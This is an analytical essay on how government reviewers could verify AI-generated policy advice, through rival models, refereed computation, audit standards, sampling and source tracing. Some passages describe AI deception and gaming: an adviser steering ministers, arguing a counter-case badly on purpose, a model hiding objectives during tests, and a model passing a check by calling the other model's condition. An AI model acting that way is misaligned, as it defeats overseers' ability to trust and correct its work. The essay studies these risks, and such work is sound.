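Repeating an analysis used to be too expensive to do routinely. Researchers have sometimes given the same data and question to dozens of teams, but such studies took months or years to organise. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI systems attempt nearly 5,000 complete analyses of three datasets, allowing up to an hour for each analysis. A scrutiny body could therefore repeat far more work than its staff could read, and the staff could concentrate on cases where the results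 differ.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a software migration in which a wrong translation had already been accepted. The error came to light because a second model, which the researchers tried only to save money, gave a different result. They treat disagreement between models as strong evidence that something needs checking, but agreement as weak evidence of correctness, because models share training data.

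### How a re-derivation would work

The scrutiny body first sets the question and the data. For the heating payment, it might ask which option saves the most money without leaving more than 500,000 poor households worse off. Every model would get the same records and the same neutrally worded question.

The wording of the instructions matters because Bertran and colleagues could steer their AI analysts with it. They told some analysts that the hypothesis was implausible and told others to search aggressively for results that supported it. The share of analysts reporting support differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference on its own. An AI auditor that screened out invalid analyses narrowed the gap but did not close it. A scrutiny body could protect itself by writing the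 instructions itself, deciding in advance how many runs to commission, and publishing every result, so that nobody can pick out a convenient one.

The rivals must not see the adviser's answer, because a model may copy it. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had one model turn the criteria for clinical trials into a formal condition. Another model then wrote a program that had to satisfy the condition. In some cases, a weaker model writing the program passed by calling the first model's condition directly instead of working out its own version. Removing these cases cut the agreement rate only from 14.3% to 13.2%. But the automatic check had accepted all of them, and Maji found them by inspecting how the programs worked.

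Each rival model would return its conclusion and its reasoning, including a program and a list of the inputs the program does not calculate. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends running each analysis many times, with models from at least two providers, because results differed even between runs with identical settings. That advice is based on one task and one dataset.

Suppose the adviser recommends the £300 payment that people have to claim, and a rival recommends paying it automatically. The automatic payment would reach all 4 million households and save £800 million. The adviser predicts that 90% of households would claim, which would save £920 million and leave 400,000 worse off, within the limit. The rival predicts 70%, which would leave 1.2 million worse off. Both programs use the same number of households, payment size and arithmetic, and the first assumption that differs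 is take-up. Staff can check that take-up is decisive by putting 70% into the adviser's program and seeing whether its recommendation changes to the automatic payment. They can ignore the different savings, which follow from the take-up rate.

Staff then rule on that assumption alone. If no more than 500,000 of the 4 million households may miss out, the claimed payment is acceptable only if take-up reaches 87.5%. Staff need only decide whether that is credible, not whether the true rate is 90% or 70%. The adviser may have taken its rate from schemes whose users had been filling in forms for years, and the rival from schemes that replaced an automatic payment with a form. Staff can tell which of these resembles the heating payment without following either model's statistics. If another rival estimated 80%, the difference between that and 70% would not matter, because both are below 87.5%.

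Sometimes the decisive choice will not be on anyone's list. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that Bertran and colleagues sorted their analysts' choices into fixed categories, and that about a third of 1,120 items did not fit. In one example, a choice outside the categories changed the conclusion. If staff exchange every listed input and the programs' results still differ, they will at least know to look elsewhere, such as at how each program cleaned the data.

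### Settling a dispute over a long computation

A weak computer can provably settle disputes between much stronger ones about the result of a computation. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) showed that a client with a weak computer can ask several powerful servers to run the same program and always find the right answer if at least one server is honest. An honest server is one that runs the program as instructed, and the client does not need to know which server that is.

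Suppose the program takes a million steps and two servers report different answers. Both started from the same state, which is a full record of the computer's memory, so there must be a step at which their states first differ. The client finds that step by repeated halving, as the judge of a debate does with a disputed total. It first asks each server for its state after step 500,000. If the two states match, the first difference comes later, and if not, it comes at that step or earlier. After about 20 questions one step is left, and the client carries it out to see which server is wrong.

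Each time, the servers can send a short cryptographic fingerprint of their memory instead of the full contents. Nobody can feasibly find two states with the same fingerprint, so a server cannot later substitute a different state. Canetti and colleagues built Quin, a working version for Windows programs, and tested it on live cloud services.

With this method, the client needs only one honest server, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest. The client can settle the honest server's dispute with each dishonest one in turn. If every server is dishonest, the client will accept a wrong answer, and if they all give the same one, there is no dispute to investigate.

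Honest servers must also get identical results, which is difficult because computers round the numbers they add. Different chips can reach slightly different totals by adding the same numbers in a different order. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) applied the method to training and running AI models. They had to write software that makes every chip use the same order. Their referee recomputes a single operation, using about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

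A scrutiny body could use this method if a department's simulation of 10 million households were too large for the body's own computers. Two contractors would run the simulation, and the body would settle any difference between their results. This would show whether the contractors ran the program correctly, but not whether an assumed take-up rate of 90% was sensible.

Competing systems can also help a referee judge predictions, provided it can check a fact. In *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025), two systems, one of them honest, help a referee choose the more accurate of two predictive models. In the simplest version, if the systems report different values, the referee looks up one disputed value and relies on the system that got it right. For a model that predicts how proteins interact, that check could be a single laboratory experiment. But nobody can look up next winter's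 take-up rate. The nearest equivalent would be a trial of the new payment in a few areas, which ministers may not have time for.

### Nuclear reactors and bank models

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has done something similar for decades. A company that wants a licence calculates how its design would behave in an accident, and NRC staff may then run a confirmatory calculation of their own. The NRC's *Independent Confirmatory Calculations* describes the programs the agency has developed for this. FAST models nuclear fuel, SCALE and PARCS model the behaviour of neutrons, and MELCOR models severe accidents. TRACE models the flow of heat and water, including when a reactor loses its coolant, so staff can check that the metal around the fuel stays below the 2,200°F limit.

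Under the NRC's *Confirmatory Analysis Job Aid* (2016), staff should run only a sample of the company's cases, and a branch chief should approve the need for the exercise. Typical reasons for doing it are a new design feature with little regulatory history, or an unusual method whose justification raises fundamental concerns. Staff should understand the company's assumptions before they start. If their results differ significantly from the company's, they ask it to explain. They should not base a finding on their own calculation alone. Staff therefore use the second calculation to decide what to ask about, which is also its role in the procedure for AI advice.

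The NRC's calculations are less independent than that procedure would require. Staff can see the company's results and may take the design figures from its application, so a mistake in those figures could affect both calculations. For new fuels designed to withstand accidents better, the agency is also working with fuel vendors and others to obtain measurements for its programs.

The programs take years to prepare. In a draft plan, the NRC (2019) set out the work needed to have them ready for reactors not cooled by ordinary water, in case staff had to confirm an applicant's analysis. A scrutiny body would likewise need contracts with rival developers before the first AI-written recommendation arrived. Regulators also face pressure to avoid duplication. In April 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a rule for using design information from reactors that the Departments of Energy or War had already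 demonstrated. Jeremy Bowen, who directs its advanced reactors office, said the agency would "build on that work, not repeat it". The proposal concerns tests that other parts of government have done, so it does not amount to trusting companies' calculations.

Banks use challenger models for the same purpose. A bank with a model that predicts which borrowers will default may build a second one and compare their predictions for the same loans. In 2011 guidance on model risk, US regulators encouraged such comparisons, which they called benchmarking, and warned that a difference did not necessarily mean the bank's model was wrong.

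The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, in a joint decision with two other regulators. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing quickly. The regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use them. A summary of the *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) from the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, still mentions "effective independent challenge". Banks can therefore go on using challenger models,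 but the guidance does not show a scrutiny body how to challenge an AI adviser.

### Honest models can disagree

Two honest models may give different policy advice without either having made a mistake, because such advice is not a fixed computation. Bertran and colleagues gave every AI analyst the same data, hypothesis and quantity to estimate. In a dataset on American voters, some analyses that passed the audit found a positive effect of watching television news and others found a negative one. Human teams also disagreed in an earlier study of whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, where 20 of 29 found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not.

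Two runs of the same model can also disagree. When Maji had one model formalise identical text in two independent runs, the results agreed only 59.3% of the time. Suppose a scrutiny body rejected advice whenever a rival model disagreed, and rivals disagreed with sound advice at a similar rate, about 41%. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong and rivals disagreed with 90% of those, the body would reject 90 wrong recommendations and 369 right ones, so about four in five of its rejections would be mistaken. Disagreement can be a reason to look for the assumption behind it, but it isn't enough to reject the advice.

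Better instructions can reduce this kind of disagreement. Bertran and colleagues traced the spread in their results to choices such as which other factors to adjust for and whether to combine data from several election years. They also gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the red-card study and let them depart from it. The new estimates clustered around the team's original one. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one method and a famous dataset, and the models may have learned the published findings in training.

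If the body specifies too much, however, the rival repeats the adviser's choices. If the heating question included the adviser's method for estimating take-up, the rival would produce 90% again, and staff would miss the disagreement they needed to see. The body could instead fix what ministers have to decide, such as the definition of "poor" and the limit on how many people may lose out, and let the rival choose how to estimate behaviour.

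Staff also need to be able to answer the question that remains after the halving. In a computation, that question is always about a single step that a weak computer can carry out. In the heating case, it could be about the adviser's model of how information spreads between neighbours. The reviewers could not assess that model when they first read it, so they would know exactly where the disagreement lay but be unable to settle it.

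### A rival of about the same ability

Working out the answer again also requires a rival about as capable as the adviser. Suppose the adviser is wrong 10% of the time and the rival 40%, and that their errors are unrelated. In 6% of cases only the adviser is wrong, and in 36% only the rival is. When just one of them is wrong, it is the rival six times out of seven, and staff would soon learn to dismiss its objections. With a rival that is also wrong 10% of the time, either model is equally likely to be the one that is wrong. Models that tend to make the same mistakes would disagree less often, and the body would miss more errors.

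Experiments support the same conclusion. In one of Maji's pairings, the two models agreed 53.0% of the time when the stronger one worked second, as a rival would, and only 14.3% when the weaker one did. Both models were small, so the exact figures may not hold for the strongest systems. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026), which concerns instructions for laboratory robots, attributes the benefit of a second model to its ability to check, not just to its being different. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that disagreement between models of similar size reliably indicates error only if the checking model is the better guide to what is correct.

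Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had several models look for them. A lightweight model from another developer did no better than the original model reviewing its own work in a fresh session. One review by the original model and one by a strong rival, GPT-5.4, together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its different developer. The reviewers were checking finished work, which is easier than producing a recommendation from scratch.

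A scrutiny body with the money and legal permission to commission a rival model might still find none of equal ability on sale, for example if one developer had moved well ahead or kept its best system for selected customers. It could run the adviser's own model again in a fresh session, but that might repeat the original mistake. A weaker rival could still propose an option that the adviser had missed. On hard questions, though, the rival's answer would often differ because it left out something the adviser had taken into account, and staff would have to recognise those cases without a model good enough to help them.

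## The view that reviewers should check only assumptions and evidence

A scrutiny body that can't find a rival as capable as the adviser can still check the assumptions and evidence behind the advice. Many reviewers have only ever worked this way. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board reads impact assessments without rebuilding them, the OBR questions departments about costings it did not produce, and financial auditors don't redo a company's bookkeeping. These reviews have still been useful, because someone who knows a subject can recognise a bad premise without following all the analysis built on it.

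On this view, reviewers of AI advice should check the facts and assumptions behind a recommendation, have a computer rerun the arithmetic, and leave the rest of the reasoning alone. The capability gap between the AI system and the reviewers' tools matters least for these tasks. Finding a cited survey and reading its results takes the same effort whoever cited it, and a former benefits officer may know unrecorded reasons why people abandon claim forms. But reviewers have to say frankly how much they have left unchecked, as auditors have had to do for years.

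### What an auditor promises

Accountants also check information other than company accounts, such as sustainability reports, and can give two levels of assurance under an international standard called ISAE 3000. ICAEW's *limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, describes both. For reasonable assurance, the accountant must reduce the risk of approving materially misstated information to an acceptably low level, where "material" means serious enough to affect a reader's decision. The accountant then gives a positive conclusion, for example that the report is accurate in all material respects. For limited assurance, the accountant gathers less evidence and gives a negative conclusion, that nothing has come to light to suggest the report is wrong.

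According to *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, an accountant giving limited assurance may rely mostly on questioning staff and looking for figures that don't fit the trend. The accountant may also examine fewer items than for reasonable assurance and seek little or no evidence from outside the company. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, partly because accountants test only a selection of items.

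According to AUASB, nobody can ordinarily quantify the level of assurance. Limited assurance is meaningful if it is likely to raise readers' confidence by a clearly more than inconsequential amount. This is a weaker requirement than it seems, because a reviewer's approval can raise a minister's confidence even if the review rejects good advice as often as bad. The standard uses the term "detection risk" for the chance that the accountant's procedures miss a material error, which is one minus the detection rate. But the overall risk that accountants try to limit covers only wrong information that passes, so false alarms don't count towards it. An accountant who queries a sound figure can usually settle the matter by asking the company for the invoice, but reviewers who query a sound figure from an AI adviser may get an explanation they can't assess.

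### The UK government's approach

British departments have guidance on checking analysis in *The AQuA Book* (2025), published by the Government Analysis Function, a network of civil service analysts. The first edition appeared in 2015, after Sir Nicholas Macpherson reviewed how the government checked its models, and the new one also covers AI. The book divides the work among four people or teams. A commissioner asks for the analysis, and an analyst carries it out and checks it. An assurer, who must be independent of the analyst, reviews those checks and adds any others that seem necessary, but does not have to repeat the analysis. An approver then decides whether everyone has done enough.

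The guidance distinguishes verification, which checks whether the analysis meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it suits its purpose. In the heating case, verification would catch a program that used the wrong payment. Validation would include asking whether take-up in long-running schemes is a fair guide to take-up in a new one.

The amount of checking should depend on how likely an error is and how much damage it could cause. When time is short, the Function wants the greatest risks checked first and the commissioner told which risks remain. This approach suits a scrutiny body that receives more reports than it can read.

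For AI and other models whose workings are hard to see, the Function puts more weight on the design of the analysis and on subject experts who can judge the results. It also expects assurers to consider whether they are qualified to check a method if the analyst changes it. With a true reasoning gap, they would not be. They might still be qualified to check what went into the method, and this view depends on that check being worthwhile by itself.

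### From a list of assumptions to a statement of assurance

The work starts with an assumptions log, which the Government Analysis Function recommends. The log describes each assumption, estimates its effect and reliability, and records who made it, when and why, and who approved it. In the heating report, the entry for take-up might give a rate of 90%, based on two schemes with long-established claimants, and mark its reliability as low. It would also record that each percentage point below 90% leaves another 40,000 poor households without a payment and saves another £12 million. An AI adviser could fill in most of the log, but an official would have to approve each assumption, so at least one person would have read it.

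Reviewers then trace the sources. A passage that matches the adviser's claim may itself cite an older study, so reviewers would follow the citations back to the original measurement and ask whether it applies to this policy. The adviser's 90% figure might come from a single pilot with a few hundred volunteers.

Rerunning the calculations takes little skill if the department has supplied the code. Reviewers can then use the same code for sensitivity testing, changing the assumptions to see which ones alter the recommendation.

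The usual method of changing one assumption at a time can miss problems. Suppose again that the recommendation fails if more than 500,000 poorer households lose out. If take-up is 88% instead of 90%, 480,000 of the 4 million lose out, and the recommendation holds. If take-up stays at 90% but there are 4.3 million poorer households, 430,000 lose out, and it still holds. If both changes happen together, 516,000 lose out and it fails. The report's 15 estimates of behaviour make 105 pairs, and a computer can test them all quickly.

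The tests also depend on how far reviewers move each assumption. If they accept an adviser's claim that take-up will be between 88% and 92%, they will never try 70%. It is safer to start from the take-up at which the recommendation changes, here 87.5%, and check whether similar schemes have ever fallen below it.

CBO lets outsiders do this kind of testing. In April 2026 it reported to Congress that it had released 51 data files in the previous year and had 25 collections of code online, including the code for ten models. One model projects tariff revenue, and another projects the balances of the Social Security trust funds. A congressional aide who could not build such a model can still look up its assumptions and dispute them.

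For people who don't write code, CBO has published a workbook based on its January 2025 budget projections. Users choose values for productivity growth, labour force growth, interest rates and inflation, and the workbook estimates the effects on revenues, spending and the deficit. It uses its own formulas, which only approximate the results of CBO's full models.

An AI adviser could supply a workbook of this kind with every recommendation. Reviewers would then be testing the adviser's simplified version, so they would have to run the full program at several settings to see whether the results matched.

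CBO also runs such tests itself. In *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026), it estimated that four economic scenarios, each taken separately, would add between $166 billion and $379 billion to the deficit for 2027 to 2036. That is about 0.7% to 1.6% of the projected $24.4 trillion. A real economic shock, however, could change several variables at once.

The reviewers finish by reporting how much assurance they have reached. The Government Analysis Function calls this an assurance statement and wants it to mention known limitations. For the heating report, the reviewers might tell the minister that they reproduced the figures, that the recommendation depends on at least 87.5% of households claiming, that the evidence for such a high rate is weak, and that they did not assess the adviser's model of how information spreads between neighbours. This would be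 more useful to the minister than a simple pass.

### How much a sample can find

Reviewers who lack the time to trace every source may check a sample. A common sample size is 59, because it is the smallest that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error when 5% of the items in a very large set are wrong.

If 20 of the 400 claims in the heating report are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 59 misses them all is

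(341/400) × (340/399) × … × (322/381) ≈ 3.8%

with one fraction for each wrong claim. The reviewers therefore find at least one error about 96% of the time. If only one claim is wrong, their chance of finding it is 59 in 400, or about 15%.

| Wrong claims among the 400 | Chance that 59 random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 20 | 96% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 1 | 15% |

To have a 95% chance of finding a single wrong claim, reviewers would have to check 380 of the 400.

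If the one wrong claim is the take-up rate, even 15% is too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that reviewers recognise an error when they check it, and a 90% take-up rate may look reasonable.

Random sampling is a good way to find out whether a report is careless throughout, but it can easily miss an error in one of the few claims a decision rests on. Reviewers would do better to examine all 15 estimates and all five choices, and to use the other 39 checks on a random sample of the 380 facts and calculations. They would then be certain to check take-up, and if 20 of the 380 were wrong, they would still have about an 89% chance of finding at least one.

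Even a careful institution can miss a mistake. According to the Government Analysis Function, the Department for Education made an error in the 2024–25 school funding allocations that its quality assurance did not detect. The department then commissioned and published an independent review. Another department trains its reviewers on a model with deliberately planted faults. If it recorded how many of the faults they found, it could estimate their detection rate.

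### How officials checked Consult

Experts spent 22 hours checking Consult, the UK government's sorting tool, in the water review. The review received more than 50,000 responses, which left about a second and a half for each, so the experts can't have read them all.

According to the UK government's evaluation of Consult, the tool first proposes themes for each question, and officials choose among them and can edit, remove or add to them. It then assigns every response to one or more of those themes. A wrong assignment may affect one response in 50,000, but a missing theme affects everyone who raised it. The Department for Transport built a similar tool and, according to Computer Weekly, chose to focus its scarce human effort on getting the themes right, which is the same idea as checking decisive assumptions first.

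The best evidence that this approach works comes from a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026) records that reviewers left Consult's choice of themes unchanged for 60% of responses and changed it for the other 40%. The ranking of themes by popularity was almost identical afterwards, so individual mistakes hardly mattered to the result that policymakers would use. But a ranking only shows how often people raised a point. If one engineer had pointed out that a proposal was physically impossible, and Consult had filed the reply under "general concerns", the ranking would have looked just as sound.

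Elizabeth Greenberg, in an article for the news site DIGIT, reports that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the tool's advantage, because whenever the groups disagreed, Consult had two different answers it could match. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives a fairer comparison using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a reviewer or tool assigns most of the right themes and few wrong ones. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the human reviewers, who scored 0.74 against each other, so it still leads on this measure, but by much less.

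People who can see an AI system's answer may simply accept it. The Department for Transport therefore tested its tool both with people who analysed the responses without seeing the tool's work and with people who saw it and could amend it. The Scottish reviewers were amending Consult's work, so some of the 60% they left unchanged may reflect deference. In its May 2025 press release, *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, the UK government said it did not expect officials to go through every response individually in later consultations. The Scottish evidence suggests that this is reasonable for counting opinions but riskier for finding a single reply that ought to stop a policy.

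### The false references in Deloitte's report

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The report had cost about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He told the Associated Press that he had found around 20 errors. They included references to works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a judge.

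Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of a generative AI system, and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

A clerk could have discovered that the book was invented by searching a library catalogue. The document had so many errors that checking even a modest sample of its references would probably have found one. Neither the firm nor the department seems to have done this before publication, so the case suggests that checking evidence is worthwhile. It also illustrates the value of subject knowledge, since Rudge found his first error without sampling the references.

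More worryingly, Rudge observed that Deloitte's corrected version replaced some false references with several real ones each. He inferred that the original claims had never rested on any particular source. An AI system can write a claim first and find support for it afterwards. Tracing the source then confirms that it agrees with the claim, but doesn't show how the adviser arrived at the claim or whether other sources disagree. Reviewers could ask the department which recommendations would change if a given source turned out to be wrong. If none would, they should look for what the recommendations do depend on.

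### Advice whose outcome nobody can verify

After a winter or two, somebody can at least count how many households claimed the heating payment. Pozniak and Sania argue in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, a July 2026 workshop paper, that foreign policy often lacks even this kind of feedback. The effects of a diplomatic decision may take years to appear and may involve countries nobody had considered. Governments hide their intentions, so an analyst can't know what the other side would have done if the decision had been different. Reviewers therefore often can't verify in advance that the advice will work.

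Pozniak and Sania want reviewers to verify the AI system's process. Reviewers would examine its intermediate steps and the logic of its decision, and split large tasks into parts small enough for someone to test. People would then put the parts back together. Suppose an adviser recommends sanctions to stop another country from selling weapons parts. Reviewers can check the trade figures, the list of alternative suppliers, the account of how earlier sanctions ended, and whether the adviser considered how allies would react. They can't check the forecast that the other government will back down, but they can insist that the adviser present it as a forecast and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

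Pozniak and Sania propose this as research and do not claim to have tested it. They screened nearly 80,000 papers, mostly by title and abstract, and identified only 12 that evaluate AI on foreign policy tasks or close substitutes for them. Splitting the task also moves the hard part to combining the components, because the conclusion may not follow even if every component is right. If people combine the components themselves, the gap between adviser and reviewer narrows, but only because the AI system no longer produces the whole recommendation.

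### True claims that mislead

Critics of this view object that reviewers could trace every source, rerun every calculation and test every listed assumption without discovering what the advice leaves out. The adviser might support its 90% take-up rate with three real schemes, all correctly described, and omit five others where between 60% and 75% of people claimed. It might assume, without saying so, that energy companies will keep giving their own discounts to poor customers after the change. It might also never mention the option of paying the 4 million households automatically.

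The adviser could leave out the same five schemes without intending to mislead, if it stopped its search for evidence early, at the schemes most like the existing payment. But a more capable adviser would also be better at choosing true facts that persuade a particular reader, and checking the facts one by one would not reveal that selection.

Auditors face the same difficulty and have a partial solution. AUASB requires the criteria for judging a report to be complete, so that a report that follows them omits nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect its readers' decisions. A company's auditor can use accounting rules, developed by others over decades, that specify what the company must disclose. No such rules exist for a recommendation about heating payments, but a scrutiny body could at least require every report to compare its proposal with keeping the current policy.

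Defenders reply that departments can make the adviser disclose more. It could have to list every option it considered, why it rejected each, how it searched for evidence and what it left out. The department could also tell it to make the strongest case against its own proposal. For the heating proposal, low take-up would be an obvious objection, and the five missing schemes would probably appear. A human analyst might need weeks to write a serious case against a proposal, and might resent the task. An AI system can write one in minutes, so a scrutiny body could reasonably ask for one every time.

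This reply works well for information the adviser has but left out, and less well for things it failed to notice, because the same model is arguing both sides. AUASB counts self-review, where people assess their own earlier work, as a threat to an accountant's independence. If the adviser's training has left it unaware that automatic payment is possible, it won't raise the option in either role. An adviser trying to steer the decision could also argue the opposite case badly on purpose, and reviewers who can't match its reasoning would struggle to tell that argument from the best one available.

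A department can fill the list of rejected options with proposals that no minister would accept, so that the favoured one looks sensible. Officials know this tactic from experience with human advisers. Reviewers can counter it by adding their own option and telling the adviser to cost it with the same program. For the heating payment, they would need to know that the government already holds the records to pay people automatically, which takes some familiarity with the benefits system but no special skill with models.

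## The view that review becomes a formality and use must be limited

Running the adviser's code, commissioning a rival model and tracing sources all end with a person judging whether something is right. If the adviser is sufficiently more capable than that person, the judgement may be no better than a guess, and the scrutiny body will go on issuing approvals that give a minister no information. On this view, governments should limit what they do on the basis of AI advice, because review can't make relying on it safe. The argument combines work from economics, AI auditing and psychology. No single author makes all of it, and some of those whose work it uses would reject the conclusion.

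### How a check can fail while the reviewers stay the same

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the mistakes they can see in an adviser's work, such as an invented source. Its other mistakes lie in reasoning they can't follow. They reject advice with one of these hidden mistakes 5% of the time, the same rate at which they reject sound advice.

At first, 100 of the adviser's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, 80 of them visibly. The reviewers catch 72 of the 80 visible mistakes and 1 of the 20 hidden ones, so their detection rate is 73%. Then the department buys a better model. Only 20 of its 1,000 recommendations are wrong, but 18 of those mistakes are hidden, and the reviewers catch about 3 of the 20. Their detection rate falls to about 14%, although they are as skilled and careful as before. A recommendation they approve now has about a 1.8% chance of being wrong, compared with 2% before review.

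The figures are invented, and visible mistakes may not disappear first. But developers can most easily correct mistakes that somebody can recognise, so it is reasonable to expect a similar pattern.

Approved advice is still safer than it was under the old model, when about 3% of it was wrong. But the reviewers would approve about 95% of the advice whether the adviser made hidden mistakes 2% or 20% of the time, so their work would not reveal that a later model was much worse in ways they couldn't see.

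Reviewers who can't assess an argument still have to give a verdict. While discussing a technical emissions case at the US Supreme Court, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted that when he got "so confused" he went with the agency (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). A reviewer who always did this would approve wrong advice as readily as right advice.

### Better-looking justifications

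Nicholas Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, is hopeful about AI in government. He argued in his essay "AGI's Bureaucratic Future" that AI could make bureaucracy easier to understand. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) James Broughel, an economist who studies regulation, objects in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that Caputo's hope "assumes the reasoning an agency displays formally is the reasoning it actually used".

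US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain the final version. Broughel thinks that most of this is a formality and that officials mostly settle the decision elsewhere. If so, an agency would use a powerful AI system to write a more thorough justification for the choice it was going to make anyway.

He also expects the information that agencies receive to get worse. Once a detailed comment on a rule takes almost no effort to write, it no longer shows that the sender has something at stake. Agencies may then discount all comments, and people with real knowledge will have less reason to write. This would be a loss. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed 52 program offices, and almost all reported that comments had changed the substance of some final rules. That finding also counts against Broughel's claim that the process is mostly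 a formality.

Caputo replied in a note published with Broughel's article. He called the danger "scrutability theater", in which agencies adopt AI to look open while working much as before. He agreed that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary, but argued that Congress, the courts and the public could use AI to examine agencies' decisions directly.

In his longer article, Caputo expects this to work because he believes that checking an output generally takes less effort than producing it, and that one audit of an AI system can serve for many decisions. Courts would ask whether the agency had tested its system, recorded its purpose and versions, and had an independent party verify the testing. If so, they would presume that the technical parts of a decision were reasonable unless a challenger identified a specific flaw. Caputo says his proposal will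 add another layer of paperwork and fail if the cost of audits rises in proportion to the complexity of the models.

Overseers would need models about as good as the agency's, as would reviewers who commission a rival. An audit would also measure only how often the system is right on the auditors' test cases, so a minister still would not know whether its heating recommendation was wrong. But Broughel's argument is mainly about motives, and agencies without AI can also justify decisions they have already made. According to a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, officials may already be too attached to a proposal to weigh comments sincerely, and extensive use of AI could make this far worse. Broughel proposes holding agencies accountable for outcomes, not keeping AI away from them.

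### Verification as the scarce resource

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which AI can do more and more tasks cheaply while people's capacity to check the results grows slowly. They treat a task as worth automating when the AI costs less than a human worker, and as verifiable when an expert can check the result for less than the checking is worth.

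Suppose that, of 100 kinds of task, AI can do 70 cheaply, people can afford to verify 50, and 40 are in both groups. AI can do those 40 safely. The other 30 that AI can do cheaply are too expensive to verify, and Catalini and colleagues call them the Runaway Risk Zone. They define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify, which here is 70 − 50 = 20 points. The gap is smaller than the risk zone because it also subtracts the 10 tasks that people can afford to verify but AI can't yet do cheaply. A government could therefore have no measurability gap and still be using a lot of advice that nobody had checked.

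The cost of verifying an answer depends on the expert's time and wage, and on how long it takes to find out whether the answer was right. An adviser could write the heating report in minutes, but nobody will know the take-up rate until at least one winter has passed. Catalini and colleagues expect organisations to use unverified work anyway, because the organisations gain from it directly while others bear much of the risk.

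British employment tribunals are an early example of writing speeding up more than checking. According to Mint's *How AI is breaking the British state*, their backlog grew by 55% in a year, in large part because of claims written with AI. But the tribunals' problem is volume, and the judges may understand every claim.

Catalini and colleagues also predict a shortage of people able to verify anything. In their model, new expertise is the product of education and practice, each raised to a power, so without practice no amount of education produces a new expert. A CBO analyst learns what a plausible take-up rate looks like partly by estimating costs for hundreds of dull bills. If an AI system took over those bills, CBO's experienced staff could still judge its work, but nobody would be learning to replace them. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, reports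 a broader argument by the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey that AI erodes institutions' expertise even when it works as intended.

Catalini and colleagues present a theoretical model and do not measure how quickly either cost is changing for government advice. The cost of verification can also fall sharply, as it did for the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. Catalini and colleagues allow for this, and recommend spending on tools that help experts see what an AI system has done and on simulated practice for beginners. For such practice, a scrutiny body could have trainees estimate the cost of old bills whose results are known. Catalini and colleagues warn against using AI to verify AI, because systems that share blind spots would give false confidence.

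### The audit gap

Some claims may be impossible to verify from an AI system's answers, however many answers reviewers examine. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, studied 21 laws, guidelines and other documents on AI. Some call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, for example. The audit gap is the difference between the access to a model that such evidence would require and the access that independent verifiers can get. At the lowest level of access, verifiers can only observe the model's outputs. Higher levels add its documentation and then its internal workings.

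They mainly argue that a model which hides an objective during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one. Both models would then pass output tests equally often, so a pass would not be evidence for or against a hidden objective, however many tests the reviewers ran.

Seth and Sankarapu write about the safety of AI models, but their argument implies that a scrutiny body could not certify, from reports alone, that an AI adviser was not steering ministers towards a goal of its own. If the adviser slanted only its most important recommendations, all the others would show no bias.

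Seth and Sankarapu think tests of outputs are enough to show that a model has a particular ability, or to set bounds on its bias. They also don't rule out detecting hidden aims. They cite experiments in which linear probes, which are simple statistical tests of a model's internal activity, caught between 95% and 99% of strategically deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. A reviewer with such a probe wouldn't need to reason as well as the AI adviser. But the probes require access to the model's internals, which outside verifiers do not have under current rules, and Seth and Sankarapu do not think such methods are mature enough to close the gap alone.

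### What reliance does to reviewers

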